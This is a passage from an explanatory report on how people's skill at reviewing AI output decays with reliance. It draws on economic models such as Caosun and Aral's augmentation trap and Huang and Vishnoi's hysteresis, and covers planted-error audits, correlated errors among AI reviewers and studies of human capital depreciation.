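At error rates between these two, either habit, reading or not reading, sustains itself. The table shows what happens to one lawyer as the AI first improves slightly and then gets worse, perhaps because the firm takes on unfamiliar kinds of contract. Each stage lasts long enough for her detection rate to settle.

| AI error rate | What she does | Her detection rate | Errors reaching clients per 10,000 contracts |
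|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Reads the drafts | 0.8 | 14 |
| 0.6% | Stops reading | Sinks to 0.2 | 60 |
| 0.7% again | Does not read | 0.2 | 70 |
| 2% | Does not read | 0.2 | 200 |
| 3% | Starts reading again | Recovers to 0.8 | 240 at first, later 60 |

Going back to the older AI doesn't undo the jump from 14 to 60 errors, because she no longer finds enough errors to make reading worthwhile. Five times as many get through as when she first worked with that AI. With a fixed detection rate, the jump would still happen, but going back would undo it. If she signs off every contract throughout, the firm's records show the same review process at every stage.

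The dividing line between the two states is a detection rate of c/(eL). If the AI errs in 2 per cent of contracts, a lawyer with a detection rate above 0.25 finds reading worthwhile, and the practice restores her rate to 0.8. At an error rate of 1 per cent she needs a detection rate of 0.5, and at 0.7 per cent she needs 0.71. The more accurate the AI, therefore, the less her skill can decline before she stops reading. Suppose she goes on leave, and her detection rate falls half the remaining distance to 0.2 every 6.5 months, which is Tatel's half-life for accuracy. If the AI's error rate is 2 per cent, she could be away for nearly two years and still start reading again when she returned. If it is 0.7 per cent, an absence of a little over six weeks would end her checking permanently.

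This can happen even if she judges the AI accurately. The product e × d is the share of drafts in which she finds an error, and she can count those drafts. If the AI's error rate is 0.7 per cent and her detection rate is 0.2, she would find 1.4 errors in 1,000 drafts, so each $10 check would save her $2.80 on average. At her present level of skill, she is right not to check. But the rule leaves out the practice she gets from each check.

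The result also depends on the assumption that she reads either every draft or none. If she still read one in five, her detection rate might stay high enough for the lower state to disappear. But an unpractised reviewer probably reads more slowly. If that raised the cost of a check to $20, the error rate would have to reach 5 per cent before she started reading again.

### Models that connect skill with review

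Plans for using AI often need an estimate of how well people review its work. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, assumes a fixed success rate for reviewers and then tests different values. When the rate is lowered from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share of cases sent to these less reliable reviewers rises by 23 percentage points, to 76 per cent, and 311 of 496 deployment policies send every case to a person.

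Gan and Gan let the reviewers' skill change. In their model, an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, which sometimes breaks down. The staff's evidence and the checker's add up, so when the checker is very good, a little more human skill catches hardly any additional errors and the organisation spends less on maintaining it. The results for three checkers, in a numerical example, are:

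| Automated checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long history, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 per cent compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. But its misses are concentrated in the first days of a breakdown, when its staff do little better than people with no special training, who would catch about 13 per cent of errors.

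This model has no tipping point. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and starts retraining as soon as the checker fails, so detection recovers. This recovery assumes that somebody notices the failure, and retraining may still come too late for the first decisions after it. If staff lose 10 per cent of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, Gan and Gan calculate that the organisation must start with 37 per cent more capability than it needs.

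Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that keeps workers engaged, through hands-on work or careful review, so that they can take over when the AI fails. Their skill measures how well they do the task alone and gives no detection rate. In the model, engaged workers learn from the AI's failures. If the AI fails with probability π, engagement builds skill at rate φ and disengagement erodes it at rate γ, then skill holds steady when the worker is engaged in a share

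h = γ / (φπ + γ)

of the work. The rarer the failures, the larger this share. *The Institutional Window* (2026) extends the model by supposing that checking a correct output also builds skill, at a fraction κ of the usual rate. The required share then becomes

h = γ / (φπ + κφ(1−π) + γ)

With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, which Singh and colleagues use in an example, the formulas give:

| How often the AI fails | Correct outputs teach nothing (κ = 0) | They teach half as much (κ = 0.5) | They teach as much (κ = 1) |
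|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 45% | 38% |
| 5% | 92% | 53% | 38% |
| 1% | 98% | 54% | 38% |

If a lawyer learns nothing from reading sound drafts, she has to stay involved in nearly all of an AI's work, even if the AI is nearly perfect, and the firm saves little by using it. If she learns half as much from sound drafts as from faulty ones, she needs to stay involved in only about half the work. Once failures are rare, the share she needs depends far more on κ, how much she learns from sound drafts relative to faulty ones, than on the AI's reliability, and neither paper measures κ.

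*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a simpler equation, in which the experience needed for checking equals the yearly hours of routine work and simulated practice divided by the yearly loss rate. If a lawyer does 600 hours of routine work and 200 hours of simulated practice a year, and loses 20 per cent of her experience a year, her experience settles at 4,000 hours. If automation cuts the routine work to 100 hours, it settles at 1,500. The equation always has one steady state, because losing experience does not lead her to practise less.

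*Deskilling Traps*, an anonymous manuscript of unclear status, combines skill, detection, reliance and the practice gained by reviewing. It reports that workers become trapped when AI reliability passes about 0.938. But the simulated novices end with a skill of about 0.05 at every reliability from 0.50 to 0.99. The threshold appears only because the definition of a trap also requires a self-awareness score below 0.3. The printed equations can't produce the final skill of 0.983 that the manuscript reports for its best remedy.

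### Whether reviewing keeps a reviewer in practice

The tipping point in the illustration depends on the assumption that reading drafts keeps the lawyer's detection rate up. If reading kept it only at 0.5, she would stop reading drafts once the AI's error rate fell below 1 per cent, instead of 0.625 per cent. If reading didn't help at all, her detection rate would sink to 0.2 whatever she did. There would be no hysteresis, but the outcome would be worse, because she would eventually stop reading drafts from any AI that erred in less than 2.5 per cent of contracts.

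Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that whether reviewing an AI's work builds skill depends on what the reviewer does while reviewing. His example is a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, supported only by a trial in trained athletes. An AI assistant correctly rates the evidence as insufficient. A reviewer who asks whether the trial studied the right people is checking the claim herself, which builds her skill even if she gets the answer wrong. A reviewer who copies the verdict learns hardly anything, even though both then read the same correct explanation.

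In the model, people check less as they come to trust the assistant. Suppose someone hears that it errs in 20 per cent of cases and gives that statement as much weight as ten verdicts of her own experience. After 24 correct verdicts, her estimate of its reliability has risen from 80 to 94 per cent. Trattner simulated three weekly practice sessions followed by an unaided test 90 days later:

| Assistant and task | Claims checked | Median gain in later accuracy |
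|---|---|---|
| Always right, and people know it | 16% | Baseline |
| Always right, but people hear that it sometimes errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Sometimes errs, and people know it | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Always right, but the task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

The simulation assumes that people learn much more from checks than from explanations. The direction of these gains follows from that assumption, so the simulation can't confirm it, and their sizes depend on the chosen parameters. Reviewers at work also get less feedback than the simulated people, who received a correct explanation after every claim. A lawyer, for example, may never learn whether a contract she approved was sound.

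The evidence from people is thin and mixed. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judging the nutrients in meals. People who answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Participants did learn from explanations given without a recommendation. In a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, people who used an AI to check claims got worse at judging new ones unaided, but the study had no comparison group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found that assistance helped immediately but led to neither skill loss nor learning. None of these studies followed professional reviewers long enough to show whether reviewing maintained their skills.

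### Whether finding an error takes the skill to do the work

A reader who couldn't run a trial can still notice that one studied the wrong people, just as the pilots Casner and colleagues studied noticed faults they could not diagnose. But to notice a missing clause, a lawyer has to think of it herself, which is much closer to drafting.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who supervised coding agents became "cognitively distant" from the code and struggled to find and fix even simple problems. The developers may just have lost familiarity with the particular program, which a few hours of reading could restore, so this is weak evidence that finding problems depends on programming skill.

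Gan and Gan point to a classification of 19,265 work task descriptions that separates producing a first version from judging whether it is fit for use. A firm could use it to record which kind of practice its staff still get, but it cannot show whether practice at one maintains skill at the other, which is the key question here. If drafting by hand helped a lawyer stay good at spotting errors, her detection rate might fall only to 0.5 when she stopped reading AI drafts. She would then start reading again at an error rate of 1 per cent, so the range of error rates in which both states sustain themselves would be much narrower.

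### Second reviewers, human and AI

Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious way out. If two lawyers each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 96 per cent. But the second lawyer finds only what the first missed, so her check is worth $10 only if

e × (1 − 0.8) × 0.8 × 2,000 > 10

which requires an error rate above 3.1 per cent. With a better AI than that, a second lawyer who trusts the first has no reason of her own to read anything. If each assumes that the other is reading, neither may read.

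An AI reviewer's skill doesn't fade with disuse, so it limits the damage when people stop checking, but it can also be the reason they stop. Suppose the drafting AI errs in 5 per cent of contracts and a second AI catches 85 per cent of those errors before a lawyer sees the drafts. Errors remain in 0.75 per cent of contracts, which is enough to keep her reading. She catches 80 per cent of them, so 15 errors per 10,000 contracts reach clients. If the second AI catches 90 per cent instead, errors remain in 0.5 per cent of contracts, she stops reading, and 50 per 10,000 reach clients. That is still fewer than the 100 that would reach them if she read the drafts without an AI reviewer.

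These sums assume that the reviewers miss different errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of AI in software security, proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the number of errors that get past a reviewer by the number expected if its mistakes were unrelated to the drafter's. For example, if an AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors planted by somebody else but 40 per cent of those made by the drafting AI, the ratio is 4. With a drafting error rate of 5 per cent, 2 per cent of contracts then get through with an error instead of 0.5 per cent.

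The available evidence suggests that AI systems share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, however, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A reviewing model from another company may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it would if its errors were independent.

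People also make some of the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson found in teams that wrote programs independently. People probably share fewer mistakes with an AI, but they can pick up its assumptions by reading its answer first. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Looking up a reference takes no rare skill, so probably hardly any of the reviewers checked. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all skip the same step.

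### How nominal review would show in data

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses public records of software projects to study 400 people who reviewed code changes written by AI agents. It covers 11,429 reviews and compares each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on the code fell by 22 per cent between reviewers' first and last tenths of reviews. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

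Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers have less to comment on in a good change, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured the quality of their code. The later reviews were also far from rubber-stamping, since nearly two thirds of them still didn't end in approval.

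An override rate is more informative if somebody has measured the AI's error rate on a separate sample. If the AI errs in 5 per cent of contracts and the reviewer changes only 0.5 per cent of them, she catches at most a tenth of the faulty ones. An override rate of 5 per cent would not prove that she catches the faulty ones, since she might be changing sound ones instead.

Planted errors give a more direct answer, and a firm needs only a few to recognise nominal review. If it plants ten, a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.8 will find six or more about 97 per cent of the time, while one with a rate of 0.2 will almost never find that many. A gradual decline takes far more planted errors to detect reliably. For a fall from 0.8 to 0.7, the firm would need nearly 300 before and another 300 after. The planted errors must also resemble the AI's own, or a reviewer may pass the test by finding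 clumsy mistakes and still miss plausible ones.

Time per item can rule out proper review without any knowledge of the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L here stands for the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. A lawyer with 30 hours a week and drafts that need half an hour each can review 60. If she approves 240, she has spent at most seven and a half minutes on the average draft. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, whose promotions reduce the hours they have for each application. After a promotion they searched less, granted more patents and granted less valid ones on average.

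A measure of review time has to count the time reviewers spend reading. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time may have been spent waiting.

Where staff review work with an automated checker, Gan and Gan suggest testing the staff alone, the checker alone and the two together. For the medium checker in their example, the model's figures imply that, at the same rate of false alarms, the staff would catch 50 per cent of errors alone, the checker about 80 per cent and the two together 91 per cent. If the two together catch only 80 per cent, the staff are adding nothing, although they can still find half the errors on their own. They may be deferring to the checker, or finding only errors that it has already found. To tell which, the firm would have to compare the errors each missed.

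## Why a decision-maker who foresees skill loss may accept it

A firm that tests its staff without AI and finds their skill declining may have good reasons to change nothing. The lawyers in Huang and Vishnoi's model respond only to how well they and the AI currently perform. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) instead models a decision-maker who knows exactly how much AI use will reduce skill and weighs that loss against the extra output.

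### Output now, skill later

In their model, a worker with skill S who hands a share u of her work to AI produces

output = (1−u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is the work she does herself. In the second part, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and βS is a contribution that grows with the user's skill. γu represents diminishing returns, since people hand over the easiest tasks first. A tool that fills in standard contracts has a high α and a low β, because a partner gets little more out of it than a trainee. A tool that suggests negotiating strategies has a low α and a high β, because only an experienced lawyer can tell which suggestions to pursue. The same AI system can do both jobs, so α and β depend on how it is used.

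With full skill set at 1, skill follows the practice-and-disuse equation, except that learning and forgetting have the same rate, κ. The equation then simplifies to

dS/dt = κ(1 − u − S)

so a worker who always hands over a share u ends with a skill of 1−u.

The decision-maker chooses reliance to maximise total discounted output,

∫ exp(−δt) × output dt

from now on. The discount rate, δ, sets how much the future counts. At a rate of 0.1 a year, output ten years away counts 37 per cent as much as today's. Caosun and Aral treat δ as the horizon of whoever decides, so a worker planning a ten-year career has a rate of 0.1 and a manager who expects to stay three years has a rate of 0.33. With the lower rate, a fully skilled worker who never uses AI has a discounted total of 10.

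### A loss that an informed person would choose

The simplest case has β = 1, so that the AI adds the same amount whatever the user's skill. Let γ = 1, κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. The best level of reliance is then

u = (α − 0.75) / 2

The figure of 0.75 is κ/(κ+δ). Each percentage point of work the worker hands over eventually lowers her skill by one percentage point, but the loss builds up over years, so with a ten-year horizon she gives it only three quarters of its full weight. She starts using the AI once α exceeds 0.75, even though her long-run output improves only if α exceeds 1.25.

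| What the AI adds (α) | Reliance | Output at first | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| 1.2 | 22.5% | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.42 | 1.05 |
| 2.75 | 100% | 2.75 | 1.75 |

At α = 1, output jumps from 1 to 1.11 on the day she starts using the AI. It then declines as her skill fades, dropping below 1 after about seven years and settling at 0.98. Her discounted total is still 10.16, compared with 10 without AI. The early gains outweigh the permanent loss for her, so she would make the same choice again.

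Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss. It can occur even when some use of the AI would help in the long run. At α = 1.1, handing over 5 per cent of the work would raise long-run output slightly, but a worker with a ten-year horizon hands over 17.5 per cent and ends up producing less than when she started.

If people already foresee the loss of skill and accept it, warning them will change nothing. Output also falls only slightly, by at most 1.6 per cent with these settings, while at α = 1 she loses 12.5 per cent of her skill. A manager who measures only output would struggle to notice the loss, even after many years.

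### When the loss becomes a trap

A worker who chooses how much to rely on AI can't, by her own reckoning, end up worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without it, because she could have chosen not to use it. Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases where someone else makes that choice and leaves her worse off than she would have been without AI.

In their example, α is 0.8, β is 1.3 and the learning rate is again 0.3. A manager with a three-year horizon sets long-run reliance at 26 per cent, while a worker with a ten-year horizon would have chosen 14 per cent. The manager's choice leaves her with 14 per cent less skill than her own would have. They do not say whether she is worse off than without AI, but the equations give an answer if γ is 1, which reproduces their figures:

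| Who decides | Long-run reliance | Long-run output | Worker's discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Worker, ten-year horizon | 14% | 0.99 | 10.25 |
| Manager, three-year horizon | 26% | 0.94 | 10.07 |
| Manager, two-year horizon | 30% | 0.91 | 9.91 |

The manager with a three-year horizon takes away most of what the worker would have gained from the AI, but the worker is still slightly better off with it. The example therefore shows overuse but not a trap. The trap begins when the manager's horizon falls below about two and a half years.

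The split between worker and firm can also arise when both have the same horizon, because skill may benefit the worker in ways the firm ignores. It lets her change employers, take on side projects or understand her field. In the earlier case with α = 1, the trap begins once each unit of skill is worth more than a sixth as much to her for these other purposes as it is for unaided output. At that threshold, she would choose half as much reliance as the firm does. Caosun and Aral expect engineers in a city with many employers to resist a workflow that erodes their skill, and engineers in a company town to have less reason to resist it.

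A firm's accounts may not show the loss of skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a firm's whole workforce and finds that every figure the manager sees is positive. It argues that the firm chooses the trap because "the account in which it would appear does not exist". Such an account would have to include regular tests of what people can do without AI.

### Five regions

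Different values of α and β lead to five long-run outcomes. The table gives Caosun and Aral's example of each, with output calculated from their equations for γ = 0.15, κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. The worker starts fully skilled and would produce 1 without AI.

| Region | Their example | α and β | Output at first | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. No use of AI | Plumbing, complex negotiations | 0.5 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
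| II. Partial use, long-run loss | Entry-level financial analysis | 0.9 and 1 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| III. Full automation, long-run loss | Customer service scripts | 1.1 and 1 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| IV. Partial use, long-run gain | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | 0.6 and 1.8 | 2.24 | 1.01 |
| V. Full automation, long-run gain | Data entry, standard letters | 1.3 and 1 | 2.15 | 1.15 |

Output rises at first in every region where people use the AI, so a firm can't tell from early results which region it is in. In region III, output nearly doubles and stays above its old level for about ten years. By then the workers have lost almost all their skill.

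The examples are illustrations, because nobody has measured α and β for these jobs. Caosun and Aral did a partial check, using ratings of how much judgement an occupation requires as a stand-in for β. These ratings separated three experiments in which AI helped less skilled workers more from two in which it helped skilled workers more. They had no measure of α, and the experiments were too short to test the predicted loss of skill.

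A firm can also move to a different region without deciding to. If doctors get used to accepting the AI's diagnoses, their judgement affects the result less and β falls. Caosun and Aral point out that this fall in β alone could turn a long-run gain into a long-run loss, although their equations keep β fixed.

### Novices who fall to zero

When β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from AI and use it more. As their skill fades they use it less, which lets some of the skill return, so everyone ends up at the same skill level. When β is below 1, less skilled workers rely on AI most and lose skill fastest. If this effect is strong enough, workers above a certain skill level become experts and those below it end up with no skill, much as in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

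In Caosun and Aral's illustration, full skill is 5 and the threshold is 1.67. They argue that a shorter horizon raises the threshold, so a manager who has a shorter horizon than a worker could make her dependent on AI when she would have chosen to become an expert.

The figure of 1.67 follows from the paper's equations only if the decision-maker ignores future skill entirely. At the paper's stated discount rate of 0.1, a complete novice who practised without AI would have a discounted total of 25, compared with 15 if she used AI for everything. Someone who looked ten years ahead would therefore never let her skill fall to zero. The illustration is a warning about short-sighted managers and doesn't show that a far-sighted one would accept the same result.

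### How more AI assistance can lower output

In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) ask whether a better AI can lower long-run output. In their model, output depends on the total of skill, effort and AI assistance, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. People put in effort until the extra output no longer justifies it. More assistance therefore leads them to put in less effort, and they need effort to build skill.

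Take one of the output formulas from their simulations, half the square root of the total, and suppose that skill, effort and assistance simply add up. People have a skill of either 0 or 0.25. Effort costs 0.5 per unit. The less skilled move up at a rate of 0.01 plus their effort, and the skilled slip back at a rate of 0.2. In the long run, the model gives:

| AI assistance | Share of people who are skilled | Average output (no AI = 100) |
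|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 100 |
| 0.15 | 35% | 109 |
| 0.20 | 23% | 108 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 102 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 111 |

More assistance never lowers the output of a person whose skill stays the same. Average output falls as assistance rises from 0.15 to 0.25 because fewer people are skilled. Once assistance reaches 0.25, the less skilled make no effort, so there is hardly any learning left to lose, and further improvements in the AI raise output again.

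Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a model with two levels of skill, more assistance lowers output over some range only if two conditions hold at the point where less skilled workers stop making an effort. First, more assistance must reduce learning proportionally faster than it increases the skilled workers' advantage in output. In this example, raising assistance from 0.24 to 0.25 halves the rate of learning but increases that advantage by less than 4 per cent. Second, people must forget fast enough, because if skills hardly fade, nearly everyone ends up skilled anyway. They conclude that basic skills are fairly safe and that newly learned, advanced ones are more at risk.

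People in the main version of this model think only of the present. When Aouad and colleagues let them plan ahead, less skilled people put in more effort, but a better AI can still lower output. Foresight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, much as in the augmentation-trap model.

Even if skill never changes, output can fall when an AI sometimes fails and people must decide how hard to work before they know whether it has. Suppose a complete task is worth 1 and doing it by hand takes an unskilled worker effort worth 0.5. Without AI, she does it all and produces 1. If an AI completes the task nine times out of ten, she does nothing and average output falls to 0.9. She is better off because she saves the effort, but her employer gets less. In Aouad and colleagues' model, this happens when the returns to extra input diminish at an accelerating rate, as they do when a task has a natural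 limit, but not with the square-root formula.

### When letting a skill go raises output

In region V, the AI alone produces more than a fully skilled person. Keeping the skill would reduce output every year, so losing it is efficient. A society that preserved every such skill would be poorer, and people have abandoned many skills without regret.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper about deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, treats the calculator as a tool that does little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. People can also put the time they save to better use. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that AI can, in principle, free workers from routine tasks for more creative and strategic ones. Caosun and Aral concede that their model leaves this out. A programmer who stops writing routine code may get better at designing systems or evaluating AI output, and if these new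 skills last, she could gain overall even in region II.

This argument is strong for data entry and standard letters but weaker where people need the same skill to review the AI's work. In the model, skill matters only through average output, and nobody outside the firm suffers when the AI makes a mistake. If a lawyer's clients bear the loss from a missing clause, the firm will ignore part of the value of her skill, just as it ignores what that skill is worth to her elsewhere.

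An invented example adds these clients to a region V case with β = 1, γ = 0.15 and α = 1.35. If the AI did all the work and nobody reviewed it, its errors would cost clients 0.3 a year. But staff review all its output at no extra cost and catch a share of errors equal to their skill.

| Reliance | Skill and detection rate | Firm's output | Clients' losses | Output minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
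| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The firm would choose full reliance, which is the worst of the three options for the firm and its clients together. The best choice for them together is about 40 per cent reliance. If the clients' losses from unreviewed errors were below 0.2, full reliance would be better than having no AI, and below 0.025 it would be the best choice. The case for letting the skill go would also hold if someone else, or another AI, could catch the errors as well as the staff once did.

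Aouad and colleagues include review in one version of their model, where skilled people are better at telling whether the AI has failed. Suppose the AI works nine times out of ten, and an expert can always tell when it has failed but a novice never can. The novice trusts it every time and makes no effort. The expert steps in when it fails, which protects the result and keeps her in practice. People can then split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, even though each person is doing what is best for herself at the time. If the novice's skill is worth 0.2 on a task worth 1, her average output is 0.92 and the expert's is 1. These averages are close, but when the AI fails, the novice delivers 0.2 and the expert still delivers 1.

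The efficiency argument also assumes that the firm knows how good the AI is and that the AI will stay that good. With data entry, a clerk can compare the result with the original document, so the firm would notice if the AI got worse even if nobody could still do the job quickly by hand, but with contracts, noticing may take the skill that the firm has let decay. If the firm then had to withdraw the AI, output in the last example would fall from 1.2 to almost nothing. At the model's learning rate, staff would need 2.3 years of full-time practice to regain half their skill.

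## Skill loss across firms, professions and generations

Retraining restores a skill only if the people who once had it still work at the firm. A firm also loses skill when experts leave and nobody replaces them. Economists have measured skill loss in individual workers and in whole factories, and recent models apply the same reasoning to professions where AI does the work that used to train beginners.

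### How fast human capital depreciates

Economists call a person's productive skills her human capital, and the yearly loss in their value depreciation. Yoram Ben-Porath wrote the standard equation in 1967. In a simplified form it is

dH/dt = a(sH)^b − δH

H is her human capital, s is the share of her time she spends learning, a is her ability to learn, and δ is the depreciation rate. The exponent b lies between 0 and 1, so each extra hour of learning adds less than the one before.

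Unlike the practice-and-disuse equation, Ben-Porath's model assumes that people lose a fixed share of their skill every year whether or not they use it, since knowledge goes out of date as well as fading. It also assumes that learning takes time away from work, whereas the lawyer learns by drafting. The model implies that people invest less in learning as they approach retirement, because they have fewer years left to benefit. A 62-year-old partner may therefore have little personal reason to keep up her drafting, even if her firm relies on her to check the AI.

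In *Interrupted Work Careers*, Mincer and Ofek (1982) looked for depreciation in the wages of married women who left paid work and later returned. The women earned less when they returned than when they left, and the drop was bigger after a longer break. Their wages then rose quickly, which fits the finding that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but their earning potential never fully recovered. Wages are an imperfect measure of skill, though. A woman may earn less after a break because she missed a promotion or because her employer expects her to leave again.

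Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2022), in *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, avoided that problem by measuring what workers produced. Greece guaranteed every education graduate a public teaching post, but graduates usually had to wait for one (*Human Capital Depreciation*, 2019, an earlier draft). The assignment process made the length of the wait partly random, so the teachers who waited longest were not simply the worst. Each extra year without formal employment lowered their pupils' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. Dinerstein and colleagues estimate that skill depreciates by 4.3 per cent a year and that a year's experience adds 6.8 per cent.

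A teacher who lost 4.3 per cent of her skill a year would take about 16 years to lose half of it, whereas Tatel's half-life for accuracy was 6.5 months. But Tatel counted only what people had gained in recent training, while a teacher's effectiveness also depends on subject knowledge and general education that may hardly fade. A modeller who used the Greek teachers' rate for a narrow skill, such as noticing a missing liability cap, could greatly underestimate the loss.

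### What factories forget

A factory's experience can depreciate much faster than a teacher's. The usual method treats experience as a stock that grows with each unit produced and shrinks by a fixed share each month:

experience this month = (1 − δ) × experience last month + last month's output

Researchers then find the value of δ that best explains the hours of labour each unit took. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) did this for the American yards that built Liberty ships in the Second World War, and estimated that a yard lost about a quarter of its experience every month. Peter Thompson (2007) re-examined the shipbuilding records and estimated a much lower rate, roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month. Lanier Benkard (2000) found that Lockheed lost about 39 per cent of its experience a year, or 4 per cent a month, while building the L-1011 airliner.

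| Skill or experience | Rate of loss | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| Greek teachers' skill | 4.3% a year | 16 years |
| Lockheed's production experience | 39% a year | 17 months |
| Shipyards' experience, Thompson | 4–6% a month | 11–17 months |
| Shipyards' experience, Argote and colleagues | 25% a month | 2.4 months |

Individual forgetting probably explains only part of the industrial rates. When a factory lays people off, it loses their knowledge, and when it changes the product, some of what the remaining staff know no longer applies. The method can also overstate forgetting, because if a factory keeps its staff during a slump in orders, each aircraft takes more hours of labour even though everyone remembers how to build it.

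A law firm that tests each lawyer separately could therefore miss knowledge that the firm has lost. Every lawyer might score as well as last year, even though the only partner who knew why the firm added a certain clause for a certain client has retired.

### An earlier model with two outcomes

Christopher Pissarides (1992) showed how skill loss can trap a whole labour market. In his model, the long-term unemployed lose some of their skill, and firms decide how many jobs to offer before knowing whom they will hire.

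Suppose a worker with up-to-date skills is worth $100,000 a year to a firm, one who has lost skill through long unemployment is worth $60,000, and a job costs the firm $85,000. If a fifth of applicants have lost skill, the average recruit is worth $92,000, more than the job costs, so firms create plenty of jobs and few people stay unemployed long enough to lose skill. If half have lost skill, the average recruit is worth $80,000, less than the job costs, so firms create few jobs, people stay unemployed longer, and more of them lose skill. Each situation sustains itself, so a temporary slump can leave unemployment high long after the cause of the slump has gone.

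This resembles Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and AI reliance, except that here the feedback comes through a firm's effects on other people. A firm that hires nobody this year does not bear the loss when applicants' skills decline, because they will apply to another firm next year. Similarly, a law firm can stop training juniors and hire lawyers who learned to draft at other firms, but this stops working once most firms do the same.

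### When nobody becomes an expert

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI causes this on a large scale. Routine work used to train juniors as a by-product. Once an AI agent costs less than a junior, a firm gives it the routine work and saves money, but nobody then gains the experience needed to check the agent. The paper calls this the Missing Junior Loop. Its full equation for expertise adds formal study to practice:

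dS/dt = a × E^γ × (P + σQ)^(1−γ) − δS

E is time spent studying, P is time spent on routine work and Q is time spent on simulated practice. σ measures how realistic the simulation is, from 0 to 1, and γ is the weight of theory. Since the equation multiplies study by practice, neither is much use without the other. If automation removes 90 per cent of practice, the equation gives:

| Weight of theory (γ) | Expertise left in the long run | Study needed to make up the loss |
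|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 215 times as much |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10 times as much |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.7 times as much |

In a profession that people learn mostly by doing, no feasible amount of study replaces the lost work. Simulated practice could, but if it were half as realistic as the work itself, people would need two hours of it for every hour of work they lost.

The paper also assumes that the cost of checking is inversely proportional to expertise. With 20 per cent of the expertise left, a check that used to cost a lawyer $10 would cost $50. Even if she still caught 80 per cent of errors, checking would pay only when the AI erred in more than 3.1 per cent of contracts, compared with 0.625 per cent before.

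These results depend on the equation for expertise leaving out time spent reviewing the AI's work. In the model, a junior could check drafts for ten years and learn nothing from them. If reviewing taught her even a third as much as drafting, she would lose far less skill. The equation also uses one rate, δ, for both forgetting and retirement, so it doesn't separate losses that a refresher course can reduce from those that only new experts can replace.

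### Juniors and seniors in one firm

*The Capability Transfer* separates the two kinds of loss. It extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with juniors and seniors, and keeps the seniors' skill constant, so the firm can lose expertise only by failing to replace them. Juniors do codified work, which has good written examples, and AI can do most of it. Seniors do the rest, which depends on judgement. Codified work starts at half of the firm's work in 2022, and its share slowly grows.

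Five per cent of seniors retire each year. If no junior ever qualified, half the seniors would be gone after about 14 years. The model sets the rate at which juniors qualify in proportion to

number of juniors × share of their work done without AI × share of the firm's work that AI does not cover

In the main simulation, the number of juniors falls by 4 per cent between 2022 and 2035, the share of their work that they hand over to AI rises to 57 per cent, and the uncovered share falls from 50 to 43 per cent. These changes multiply, cutting the rate at which juniors become seniors to 36 per cent of its 2022 level. The table compares this result with that for a firm that gives juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do without AI.

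| | 2022 | 2035, main simulation | 2035, with unaided hard work for juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors qualifying as seniors (2022 = 100) | 100 | 36 | 59 |
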